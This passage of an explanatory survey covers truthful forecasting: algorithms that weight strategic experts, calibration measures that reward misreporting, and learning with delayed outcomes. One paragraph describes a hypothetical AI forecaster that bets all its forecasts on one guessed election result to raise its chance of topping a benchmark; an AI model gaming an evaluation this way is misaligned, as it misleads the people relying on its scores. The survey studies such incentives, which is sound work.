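Suppose there are ten experts with equal weights, η is 0.5, and nine of them report a 0% chance of rain. The tenth believes the chance is 50%. If it rains, the other experts' combined weight falls from 9 to 4.5, so each unit of weight she keeps is about twice as large a share of the total as it would be on a dry day. Her best report is therefore about 62%. This raises her expected share of the weight only slightly, from 12.57% to 12.66%, but the algorithm receives a forecast 12 percentage points above what she believes.

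Freeman and colleagues avoid the division. If expert i has probability π_i and loss ℓ_i, their Weighted-Score Update (WSU) sets

new π_i = π_i × (1 − η(ℓ_i − average loss))

where the average weights each expert's loss by her current probability. Experts who do better than average gain exactly what the others lose, so the probabilities still add up to 1. An expert's own loss also enters the average, but only in proportion to π_i, so her new probability is still a straight line that falls as her loss rises. She can't influence the rest of the formula. If the loss is strictly proper, her best report is her belief, whatever her rivals say.

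For example, suppose two experts each start with 50% of the weight and report a 90% and a 30% chance of rain. If it rains, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, and the average is 0.25. With η = 0.5, their weights become 56% and 44%.

The formula comes from research on wagering, where people bet on their own forecasts and divide the pot according to their scores. Here each expert bets a fraction η of her probability. If she bet all of it, one bad forecast could take nearly all of it away, and she might need a long time to recover. Freeman and colleagues prove that the regret over T rounds with K experts is at most 2√(T ln K). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 303, or 0.03 per round. For bounded losses in general, no algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth even with honest experts, so giving experts a reason to be honest does not worsen the rate in this setting.

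When experts are honest, squared error allows a better guarantee. An exponential update that averages the forecasts can keep the total regret at a constant multiple of ln K, however many rounds there are. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm can match that.

They also tested WSU on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. The 2018–19 season had 267 games, and 302 people forecast all of them. WSU performed almost identically to the standard update, and the exponential update did better than both. But all the algorithms received the same forecasts, from people who had no reason to care how any algorithm weighted them. The test therefore shows that WSU loses little accuracy compared with the standard update, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy honest reporting gains.

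### When the algorithm hears only one expert

Asking every expert for a forecast can be too expensive. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) gives the example of an agency that pays one forecaster $1,000 to research each event and gets no forecast from the others. Forecasters want the agency to hire them again, and the agency has to learn which forecasters are good only from the forecasts it pays for. This is a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which a gambler can learn about only by playing it.

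The usual approach is to estimate every expert's loss. The estimate is zero for experts the algorithm didn't choose, and for the chosen expert it is her loss divided by the probability of choosing her. These estimates are right on average, but if the algorithm chooses someone with probability 1%, a loss of 0.5 becomes an estimate of 50. Putting that number into WSU could produce a negative probability. Freeman and colleagues' version, WSU-UX, therefore chooses an expert uniformly at random in a fraction γ of the rounds, so that nobody's probability gets too small. They proved that its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3). With honest experts, the best algorithms achieve √T. Over a million rounds, these rates are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and the number of experts.

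It was unclear whether WSU-UX was really that slow or whether the proof was too pessimistic. On the football data, it did only slightly worse than a standard algorithm with the √T guarantee. Mortazavi and colleagues showed that the worst case is real, using just two experts. During the first 1% of rounds, expert 1 has a loss of 1 and expert 2 a loss of 0. After that, the losses swap for good, so expert 1 is by far the better of the two overall. But the early rounds push her probability so low that the algorithm learns about her mostly from rare random choices, each of which produces a huge estimated loss. In the range of settings where neither learning nor random choice is obviously too costly, the regret is at least a constant times each of

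1/η, ηT/γ and γT

Learning slowly adds 1/η to the regret, noisy estimates add ηT/γ, and choosing at random adds γT. The product of these three terms is always T², so at least one of them must be T^(2/3) or more, however η and γ are tuned.

In *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, Zimmert and Marinov (2024) trace the problem to WSU's linear update, which approximates the exponential update well for small losses but poorly for the huge estimates produced by dividing a loss by a small probability. They roughly correct this with a small change to the formula, multiplying the chosen expert's loss by 1 − η/π, where π is the probability of choosing her, before dividing it by π. The change preserves the experts' incentives because an expert can't affect this factor through her current report, and her future probability still falls linearly as her loss rises. The corrected algorithm's regret grows no faster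 than √(KT log K).

They also propose an algorithm, LB-Prod, that doesn't estimate losses. It takes probability from the chosen expert, equal to η × her probability × her loss, and divides it among all the experts in proportion to the squares of their probabilities. The squares make this fair because an expert with probability π is chosen only a fraction π of the time, and the amount she gives up when chosen is also proportional to π. On average she gives up an amount proportional to π² times her loss and receives an amount proportional to π², so she gains if her loss is below an average that is the same for all experts. A third algorithm achieves √(KT), the best possible rate even with honest experts. This resolves a question WSU-UX had left open by showing that truthfulness doesn't have to slow learning when experts care only about the next round.

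### Experts who plan ahead

Most experts presumably care about more than the next round. Freeman and colleagues show that WSU isn't truthful for an expert who looks two rounds ahead. In their example, she believes 70% about the first event and 60% about the second, and her only rival reports 40% and then 0%. She expects to beat the rival in the second round. The amount she can gain in that round is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is her probability at the start of it, so she can gain most when π is one half. A large change in π in the first round, in either direction, would therefore reduce her expected gain in the second. She can make the change smaller by moving her first report towards her rival's. With η = 0.5, her best first report is about 69.4%.

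The distortion is tiny in this case, and Freeman and colleagues expect WSU to be the better practical choice even when experts plan ahead. They leave open whether the distortion can be much larger in other cases.

An exactly truthful alternative builds on Witkowski and colleagues' contest lottery, which awards one point per event, with better odds for better forecasts. An online algorithm could hold this lottery for all past events and follow the expert with the most points. With the original lottery, this algorithm can fail badly. If two experts report only 0% and 100%, and always disagree, the one who is right is certain to win the point. The algorithm then always follows the current leader, and a sequence of outcomes can make each leader wrong as soon as the algorithm follows her. Freeman and colleagues changed the formula so that each point always depends partly on luck. In the same situation,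 the expert who is right wins the point 75% of the time. They proved that this version is truthful for experts who plan ahead, but its regret seemed to fade only in experiments, without a proof.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first algorithm with a proof of both properties. It turns the lottery around, so that points are bad. Before each round, it does the following:

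1. For every past event, it picks one expert at random.
2. It gives that expert a "sad point" with probability ½ + ¼ × her loss on that event.
3. It follows the expert with the fewest sad points and breaks ties at random.

In the next round, the algorithm redraws everything, including the lotteries for old events. A sad point can only harm an expert, and honesty gives her the lowest chance of getting one. This is true for every event and every future round, so honesty is her best strategy whether she cares about tomorrow, next year or a prize at the end. This requires her to regard the events as independent, as in the original contest.

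The regret grows no faster than √(TN) log T, where N is the number of experts, compared with √(T log N) when experts are honest. With 100 experts, √N is 10 and √(ln N) is about 2.1, so the bound is substantially larger even before the extra log T. The difference arises because the algorithm uses only one expert's loss from each event. Giving every expert a separate chance of a sad point would use all the information, but the mechanism would no longer be truthful, because the same outcome would affect both an expert's points and her rivals' points. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful algorithm can avoid the factor of √N, but they haven't proved it.

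They also adapt the method to the case where the algorithm receives a report only from the expert it chooses. It learns only from rounds in which it chose an expert at random, and its regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) N^(1/3) log T. Zimmert and Marinov's √T results don't apply because their experts look only one round ahead. Komiyama and colleagues believe, also without proof, that T^(2/3) regret is the best any truthful algorithm can achieve with experts who plan ahead, which would mean that foresight makes the problem harder.

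An algorithm can have much lower regret if it accepts slightly dishonest reports. Frongillo and colleagues' contest rule, run online, has a regret of order √(T ln K) even when experts plan ahead, and no expert gains by straying from her belief by more than an amount of order 1/√T. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) looks for a similar compromise when the algorithm chooses several experts at once, much as the Good Judgment Project rewarded its top 2%. It assumes that experts look only one round ahead. One of its algorithms adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the experts with the lowest results. Noise from a Laplace distribution guarantees that the experts stay nearly honest, but noise from a bell curve, where large values are rarer, doesn't.

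## Calibration error used as the score

A weather service that wants the public to take its forecasts at face value might score its forecasters on calibration alone. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The service groups the days by what the forecaster said, measures how far each group's frequency of rain was from the stated probability, and averages these distances, weighting each group by its size:

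ECE = Σ_q (n_q / T) · |f_q − q|

Here n_q is the number of days she reported q, f_q is the share of those days when it rained, and T is the total number of days.

ECE can change a lot when the reports barely change. If a forecaster says 50% on a hundred days and it rains on fifty of them, her ECE is zero. If she says 50.01%, 50.02% and so on, every day becomes a group of its own, with a frequency of 0 or 1, and her ECE jumps to about 0.5. Smooth calibration error avoids this by treating nearby reports almost alike. With q_t and o_t for the report and outcome on day t, it is

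(1/T) · max_f Σ_t f(q_t)(o_t − q_t)

where f can be any function of the report that stays between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the report does. Since f must give 50.01% and 50.02% nearly the same weight, errors in opposite directions still cancel.

### Hiding bad luck behind easy forecasts

Suppose a forecaster says 50% for each of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and 54 land heads. She then learns that the next eight tosses will all be tails. If she honestly says 0% for heads on each, her 50% group stays four percentage points off. If she says 50% for each, that group ends with 54 heads in 108 tosses, so its calibration error is zero.

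| Average over the 108 tosses | Says 0% for the last eight | Says 50% for the last eight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.037 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 0.642 | 0.693 |

The eight false reports add 8 × 0.25 = 2 to her total squared error and hide the only useful information she had. Both calibration measures still give them a better score, because the measures depend only on whether errors cancel among days with the same or similar reports.

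*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which the trick always works. Events come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen, and one that certainly will. The forecaster says 50% for heads. If the coin lands heads, she also says 50% for the impossible event, and if it lands tails, she says 50% for the certain one. Exactly half of the events she gives 50% then happen, so her calibration error is zero. An honest forecaster would be off by about four heads after 100 blocks, and this error grows with the square root of the number of blocks. But the honest forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, would be half of hers.

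A forecaster can also get a low calibration error by giving uninformative forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between a third and two thirds. ECE groups events by forecast, and an honest forecaster almost never gives the same number twice, so each event forms its own group and her ECE averages about 0.48. Someone who says 50% every time has an ECE of about 0.04 after 100 events. Hartline and colleagues prove that under the usual measures, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

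Analysts usually respond by sorting the reports into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that with m bins and n events, an honest forecaster's error from chance alone is of order √(m/n). If she instead puts all her reports in one bin, it is only of order 1/√n.

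### Calibration without any knowledge of the weather

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who can randomise her forecasts can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, even if an adversary chooses the weather to make her miscalibrated. If she can't randomise, the adversary can work out each forecast in advance, then make it dry whenever she puts the chance of rain above 50% and rainy otherwise. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, point out that this keeps her expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.5 or above. If she draws each forecast at random, the adversary may know the odds of each draw but has to choose the weather before seeing the result.

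The result was hard to believe. Several journals rejected the paper without review because the theorem "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear in print, as Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts*. Hart's own proof, from 1995, treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" and goes as follows:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. She could then work out the chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values.
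2. Rounding would put her off by at most 1/(2N). Over enough days, luck would add no more than that on average.
3. So she has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use.
4. In a finite game with randomised strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem turns this into something much stronger: she has one strategy that works against every rainmaker.

Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. A thousand days are therefore enough for an error of ten percentage points, and a million for one point. The proof doesn't construct the forecasting strategy, but others have found simple strategies that work.

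Under this classical guarantee, total error, which is T times the average, grows no faster than T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, credits Dagan and colleagues with first beating that rate in 2025, and gives a method that runs in a reasonable time. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) lowers the exponent to about 0.663. The exponent can't go below about 0.544.

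A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence of skill, especially under smooth calibration error. An honest expert who forecasts fair coins has a total error of order √T over T rounds, and a forecaster who knows nothing can achieve the same order on any sequence. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) attributes the bound for the uninformed forecaster to Qiao and Zheng.

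Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is like ECE but squares each group's distance before averaging. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group, so it is low when the forecaster has separated wet days from dry ones. A forecaster can't lower it without knowing something about the weather. In the coin example, the honest forecaster's total score of 0.231 consists of 0.0015 for calibration and 0.230 for refinement. Lying about the last eight tosses eliminates the 0.0015 but raises her refinement score to 0.250.

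### Scoring a random half of the forecasts

The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster who correctly predicts 50% for every toss of a fair coin still averages 0.25 per toss, no matter how many tosses there are. Haghtalab and colleagues asked for a measure that is complete, meaning that the average error of correct forecasts goes to zero as data accumulate, and sound, meaning that the average error of systematically wrong forecasts does not. They then checked whether the existing measures with both properties were also truthful.

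All of the calibration measures examined were far from truthful, meaning that a forecaster could get a much lower penalty by misreporting her beliefs. Under ECE, there are cases in which a strategic forecaster receives no penalty while an honest one's total penalty grows in proportion to T, the number of forecasts. Under smooth calibration error and several related measures, there are cases in which the strategic forecaster receives no penalty and the honest one's grows as √T. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error penalizes honesty for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Honest forecasts lead to a total error of order √T, while a forecaster who adjusts to her past errors can keep it to a power of log T.

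Their remedy, the subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE), includes each forecast with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error of those included, and averages this over all possible selections. The forecaster can no longer tailor its forecasts to a known surplus, because the surplus varies between selections. In the coin example, lying about the eight tails cuts the total smooth calibration error from 4 to 0, but the subsampled version only from about 2.6 to 2.1.

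The theorem guarantees only that an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant times the lowest that any strategy could achieve, so some incentive to lie remains. This bound holds for any distribution of outcomes, including ones in which events depend on each other. The measure is also complete and sound, and a forecaster who knows nothing can keep her total penalty over T rounds to order √T even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. That is useful for designing algorithms, but it also makes a low SSCE weak evidence of expertise.

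### Exact truthfulness for a fixed set of forecasts

The measure in Hartline and colleagues' title removes the incentive entirely in an easier setting, in which the forecaster submits all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes and the outcomes are independent. A hospital might test a diagnostic model this way on a stored set of scans. Averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) works like this:

1. Draw a cutoff c at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below c and the rest.
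2. In each bin, add up the reports, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all possible cutoffs.

To see why honesty is best, take a bin in which the true probabilities sum to P and the reports sum to R. If Y of the events happen, then

E[(R − Y)²] = (R − P)² + Σ p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over the events in the bin. The last term is noise. Added over both bins, it covers every event once, so it comes to the same total however the forecaster's reports divide the events. All she can affect is (R − P)², which is zero if she is honest.

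The ordinary binned measure with squared distances divides each bin's square by the number of events in the bin. Each bin then contributes about the same amount of noise regardless of its size, so ten bins contribute about ten times as much noise as one. This is why merging everything into a single forecast improves the score under the ordinary measure but not under ATB.

A forecaster who knows more can also get a lower expected ATB. Take the two calibrated forecasters from before, one who always says 30% and one who says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. If each day's type is random, their expected ATBs over T days are 0.21/T and 0.09/T, their Brier scores divided by T. If the number of days of each type is fixed in advance, however, their expected ATBs are equal. Hartline and colleagues therefore prove strict truthfulness only for random samples of cases.

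Lu and colleagues extend the method to questions with more than two possible answers, again for fixed data sets with independent outcomes. They give truthful measures for the whole list of probabilities and for each answer taken separately. A third common test uses only confidence, the probability a model gives its top answer. Squaring isn't enough for this test, because the model can change which answer is on top. Suppose the true probabilities of four answers are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A model that reports these probabilities has a noise term of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per question. A model that instead gives the second answer as its top answer, with 25% confidence, is just as well calibrated, but its noise term is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19.

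The fix is to add the model's error rate to the score, with a weight that shrinks as the data set grows. On the same scale, the honest model then scores 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, and the other model scores 0.19 + 0.75 = 0.94.

Truthful calibration measures also seem to make comparisons between models more stable. Lu and colleagues tested many versions of one image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled pictures. Changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relation between calibration error and predictive quality under the usual confidence measure, but not under the truthful measures.

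### Why sequences are harder

ATB is no longer truthful when forecasts come one at a time. After 100 tosses and 54 heads, the forecaster knows she has seen four more heads than she forecast, so she can bring her ATB to zero by saying 50% for the eight certain tails. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that no measure for sequences can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent.

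Their argument is easiest to follow for a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose n fair coin tosses come first, followed by n tosses that are certain to land heads. In the very unlikely case that all the fair coins land tails, an honest forecaster would have n forecasts of 50% that all failed and n correct forecasts of 100%. If she keeps saying 50% instead, her record is perfectly calibrated, with n heads in 2n tosses. With enough data, a complete and sound measure must give this record the better score. She can therefore get a slightly lower expected error by lying in this case and being honest in every other. A longer argument covers measures that depend on order. Gokul and colleagues note that Dewasurendra independently proved related results.

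The unavoidable gain from lying can be exponentially small, though, and Gokul and colleagues show how to get close to that. They start from the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for bad luck, count anything below zero as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score:

max(smooth calibration error − τ, 0) + λ · Brier score

An honest forecaster almost never exceeds the allowance, so she has almost nothing to gain by evening out her record, and the Brier term worsens her expected score if she lies. With τ and λ both equal to T^(−1/4) and T large enough, honest forecasting has an expected score within a factor of 1 + e^(−√T/64) of the best any strategy could achieve. For a million forecasts, the formula gives an excess of less than one part in a million. This guarantee is much stronger than the one for SSCE, which has an unspecified constant factor. Both hold for any distribution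 of outcomes.

However, the allowance τ makes the measure insensitive. With a million forecasts, τ is about 0.03, so errors below three percentage points do not count towards the calibration term. With 108 forecasts, τ is 0.31, so nearly no error would count.

### Recalibrating forecasts without losing accuracy

Another option is to score forecasters with a proper loss and leave calibration to an algorithm that corrects their forecasts. Kuleshov and Ermon (2016), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, call this online recalibration. Each day an existing model gives a forecast, and the algorithm replaces it with another before seeing the outcome. The new forecasts should be calibrated and have almost as low a loss as the old ones.

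Whether a model can be recalibrated without worsening its score depends on the loss. Suppose it rains on a random third of days and the model always says 0%. Without further information, the only calibrated forecast is a third. Under absolute error, the model averages 0.33 and the calibrated forecast averages 0.44, so recalibrating makes the score worse. Under the Brier score, recalibrating improves the score from 0.33 to 0.22. More generally, Kuleshov and Ermon prove that such recalibration is always possible, to any desired precision, if the loss is proper and meets mild conditions, such as a limit on how large it can get. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee it if the loss is improper.

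Their algorithm sorts the model's forecasts into narrow buckets and runs a separate calibration method like Foster and Vohra's in each one. If the algorithm is calibrated, it rains on about 40% of the days in a bucket for which it says 40%. When all those days must get the same forecast, the observed frequency gives the lowest proper loss. The model gave them all roughly the same number, so its loss can't be noticeably lower than the algorithm's. Under an improper loss, the observed frequency may not be the best forecast, and the argument fails.

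Later methods need far fewer rounds. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) compares how many rounds each method needs to reach a calibration error of ε while adding at most ε² to the Brier score. Kuleshov and Ermon's method needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ rounds. The method in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun, 2023) needs on the order of 1/ε⁴, and Hu and colleagues' own method needs 1/ε³, which they prove is the best possible. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the three methods need 100 million, 10,000 and 1,000 rounds respectively.

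Recalibration can also lower the loss. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the model forecast 70%, the algorithm now forecasts 40%. In the long run this removes the calibration part of the Brier score and keeps the refinement part, for any sequence of weather, provided the model doesn't use too many different forecasts. They call this "calibeating". The simple version's forecasts aren't necessarily calibrated, but they also give a randomised version whose forecasts are.

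### One forecast for users with unknown purposes

Using a proper loss still requires choosing one, and different users care about different errors. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues avoid this choice in *U-Calibration* (2023) by requiring low regret under every bounded proper loss at once. They measure regret against the best single forecast repeated every day, which is the overall frequency of rain. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any of these losses.

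This protects users whose purposes the forecaster doesn't know, because anyone who acts on a forecast has a proper loss, whether or not they have ever written it down. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs someone 1 and getting wet costs 5. If she trusts the forecast, she carries the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Her cost then depends only on the forecast and the weather:

- forecast above 20%: she pays 1, rain or shine
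- forecast of 20% or less: she pays 5 if it rains and nothing otherwise

If the forecaster believes the chance is p and reports p, the user's expected loss is the smaller of 1 and 5p. No other report could make it lower, so this loss is proper. The same reasoning works for any user and any set of actions. Therefore, if a forecaster has low U-calibration error, no user would have gained much by ignoring the forecasts and acting every day on the overall frequency.

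Low regret under the Brier score alone doesn't give this protection. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, and the forecaster says 50% on the first day and then reports the frequency of rain so far. Over 1,000 days, her total Brier regret is only about 2.4. But the frequency is above 50% after each wet day and exactly 50% after each dry day. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% therefore carries it on every dry day and leaves it at home on every wet one. That person makes the wrong choice on all 1,000 days, while making the same choice every day would have been wrong on only 500.

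*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding random noise to the running frequency. The noise's typical size shrinks roughly as 1/√t on day t. After 1,000 days it is two or three percentage points, far more than the difference that misled the umbrella carrier, so she now errs about half the time. The noise adds only about log T to the total squared error. The method keeps regret to order √T for every bounded proper loss and to order log T for the Brier score, whereas earlier methods could have regret of order √T for both. For K possible outcomes instead of two, *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) gives a method whose expected regret is at most 4√(KT) for each bounded proper loss.

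U-calibration is easier to achieve than calibration, since total ECE can't stay at order √T against every adversary, but it is a weaker guarantee. Suppose a forecaster says 25% on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always does, half the time each. Hu and Wu note that her U-calibration error is zero, because no user would have done better with a constant 50%. But a user who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 80% would never prepare, even though it always rains on the 75% days. Hu and Wu instead measure the most that any user could gain if each forecast were replaced with the frequency that followed it. They give an algorithm that brings this down to order (log T)/√T per round, which is only a factor of log T worse than the rate for U-calibration.

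U-calibration error is a poor score for forecasters, although every loss that goes into it is proper. Honest forecasts serve each user best, but the score depends only on the largest regret of any user, and the forecaster can reduce that by misreporting. Suppose 100 fair coin tosses are followed by 100 tosses that are certain to land heads. If she honestly forecasts 50% for the fair coins and 54 of them land heads, users who act only on forecasts above 51% will wish they had acted on every toss. If she forecasts 60% for the fair coins, those users do act on every toss, and nobody has any regret unless more than 60 of the fair coins land heads, which has a probability of about 2%. Users with thresholds between 50% and 60% can expect to lose by acting on the fair coins, but the score doesn't include this loss, because the constant forecast used for comparison would have led them to do the same.

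Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that scoring a random half of the forecasts doesn't fix this. They also prove that the conflict is partly unavoidable. If a measure is complete and always at least as large as some fixed fraction of the worst user's regret, then in some cases an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to T, while a strategic forecaster's grows only as √T. These cases depend on probabilities that are exactly at a user's threshold, where a tiny change in the forecast changes the action.

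The paper's alternative, step calibration error, is the largest gap, over all cutoffs, between the sum of the forecasts at or below the cutoff and the number of those forecasts for which the event happened. In the coin example, saying 60% would create an expected gap of about 10, compared with about 4 for an honest forecaster. With random subsampling added, an honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the best strategy's if the outcomes are independent. For dependent outcomes, the guarantee also requires a little random noise in each true probability, and the factor grows slowly as the noise shrinks.

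## Outcomes that arrive late and in correlated blocks

The online algorithms described so far receive each outcome before making the next forecast. If outcomes arrive much later, a forecaster can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone finds out. A bad forecaster can then have a lower total loss than a good one, even under a strictly proper loss.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied an extreme case in which outcomes fall further and further behind the predictions. They wanted an algorithm that learns from smaller, finished computations to predict the results of ones too large to run. For example, it might predict whether the 10th digit of π is a 7, then the 100th, then the 1,000th, with each digit taking longer to compute than the last. If it can't compute a digit in time, it should give a probability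 of about 10%. Because a digit of π is fixed, it is hard to say what its "correct" probability is, so they analysed random outcomes instead.

### The gambler and the coins

In the main example, forecasters predict fair coin tosses under squared error. They predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they learn how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it.

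An honest forecaster says 50% every time and loses 0.25 per prediction, however the coins land. A "gambler" always says 100% for heads, and loses nothing when a coin lands heads and 1 per prediction when it lands tails. The gambler's expected loss is therefore 0.5 per prediction, twice the honest forecaster's. A second gambler always says 0%. If the coins alternate after two tails, their total losses are:

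| Coin | Predictions | Result | Always 100% | Always 0% | Honest (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 11 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 100 | heads | 11 | 100 | 27.75 |
| 4 | 1,000 | tails | 1,011 | 100 | 277.75 |
| 5 | 10,000 | heads | 1,011 | 10,100 | 2,777.75 |

After two tails and a head, the first gambler has lost 11 and the honest forecaster 27.75. If the next coin lands tails, their order reverses, and a head after that reverses it again. These swings never shrink, however long the record, because the latest coin always accounts for at least 90% of the predictions so far. Total loss therefore mostly measures luck on a single toss. If the forecasters predicted each coin only once, the gambler would have less than a one in a million chance of being ahead after 100 coins.

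These swings mislead an algorithm that weights experts by their total loss. Suppose it uses the exponential update with η = 0.1 and starts with equal weights on the honest forecaster and the first gambler. After three coins, the gambler has 84% of the weight, so the algorithm assigns heads a probability of 92% in each of its 1,000 predictions about the fourth coin. If that coin lands tails, the algorithm loses about 850 on it, while the honest forecaster loses 250.

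Garrabrant and colleagues call a forecaster consistent if its expected regret per prediction goes to zero, and they show that no forecaster is consistent when both gamblers are in the pool. Nobody has any information about the current coin, so every forecaster's expected loss is at least 0.25 per prediction. But whichever way the coin lands, one gambler loses nothing on it, and that gambler's average loss so far is less than 0.1 per prediction. Expected regret is therefore more than 0.15 per prediction at the end of each coin's block, even for the honest forecaster, who makes the best possible predictions.

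Something similar can happen in tests of AI forecasters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 from 2023, when it considers the presidential election a toss-up. If it picks a winner and bases all its other forecasts on that guess, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one. They argue that this gives it a much better chance of topping a benchmark than calibrated forecasts would. Contestants competing for a prize take the same kind of gamble, but here one guess affects many questions at once. They don't report finding a real system that does this.

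### Why reweighting doesn't solve the problem

An obvious fix is to give later predictions less weight. If the nth prediction has weight proportional to 1/n, each coin counts about equally. The 100 predictions about the third coin, for example, together weigh about as much as the 1,000 about the fourth. The honest forecaster then pulls ahead as the number of coins grows.

But this works only because the weights happen to suit the block lengths. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a second environment, in which forecasters predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times. The sum of 1/n over the first N predictions grows like ln N, so the total weight up to the kth coin is roughly proportional to 10^k. The latest coin again has about 90% of the weight, so the gamblers' scores swing as before. Someone who knew the block lengths could choose weights to fit them, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that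 this is close to building the right forecaster into the algorithm.

### When delays are limited

Shorter delays cause much less trouble. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich introduced in 2002 for delays of a fixed length. If every outcome arrives nine rounds late, the method runs ten copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, so the first copy handles rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on. By the time a copy predicts again, the outcomes of all its earlier predictions have arrived.

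If the ordinary algorithm's regret over n rounds is at most f(n), and outcomes arrive d rounds late, the combined regret is at most

(d + 1) × f(n/(d + 1))

For an algorithm whose regret bound is √n, this gives a bound of √((d + 1)n). Over 10,000 rounds, a delay of nine rounds raises the bound from 100 to about 316. The average regret per round still goes to zero as n grows. When this method uses the best ordinary algorithm, no other method does better in the worst case. The proof uses outcomes that change only once every d + 1 rounds, a milder version of the blocks of identical coins.

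Joulani and colleagues extend the method to delays that vary. Their algorithm gives each prediction to a copy that isn't waiting for an outcome, and starts a new copy if all of them are waiting. They show that delay adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it when the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

In the coin environment, this method needs a separate copy for each of the 10,000 predictions about the fifth coin. Each copy has almost no experience, and the bound on their combined regret grows in proportion to the number of predictions.

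Later work gives bounds that depend on the total delay, the sum of the waiting times for all the outcomes. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, study an agent that repeatedly acts in an environment with changing costs. If the agent eventually learns all the costs, its regret over K episodes with total delay D is of order √(K + D), even if individual delays have no upper limit. So an agent can learn from outcomes that arrive later and later, as long as the total delay grows more slowly than the square of the number of rounds. The total delay for the coins grows too fast to meet this condition. After the fifth coin it is about 50 million rounds, and its square root, about 7,100, is too large to give a useful bound on regret over only 11,111 predictions.

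Squared error allows stronger results when no delay is long, because its expected value curves upward around the best report. For a class of losses that includes squared error, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds if the longest delay is fixed. Over a million rounds with delays of ten, its bound is of order 150, compared with about 3,200 for a bound that scales with the square root of the total delay. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) converts problems with delays into problems without delays in which the algorithm is penalized for changing its predictions.

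### How EvOp finds the honest forecaster

Since regret can't go to zero in the coin environment, Garrabrant and colleagues aim for something else. Their algorithm, EvOp (short for "eventually optimal"), tries to make the same predictions as the best forecaster, even if a gambler has a lower total loss. It tests each forecaster A against each rival B:

1. EvOp finds the first prediction on which A and B differ by more than some threshold, 1/m.
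2. It waits for the outcome of that prediction, then looks for the next one on which they differ by more than 1/m, and so on.
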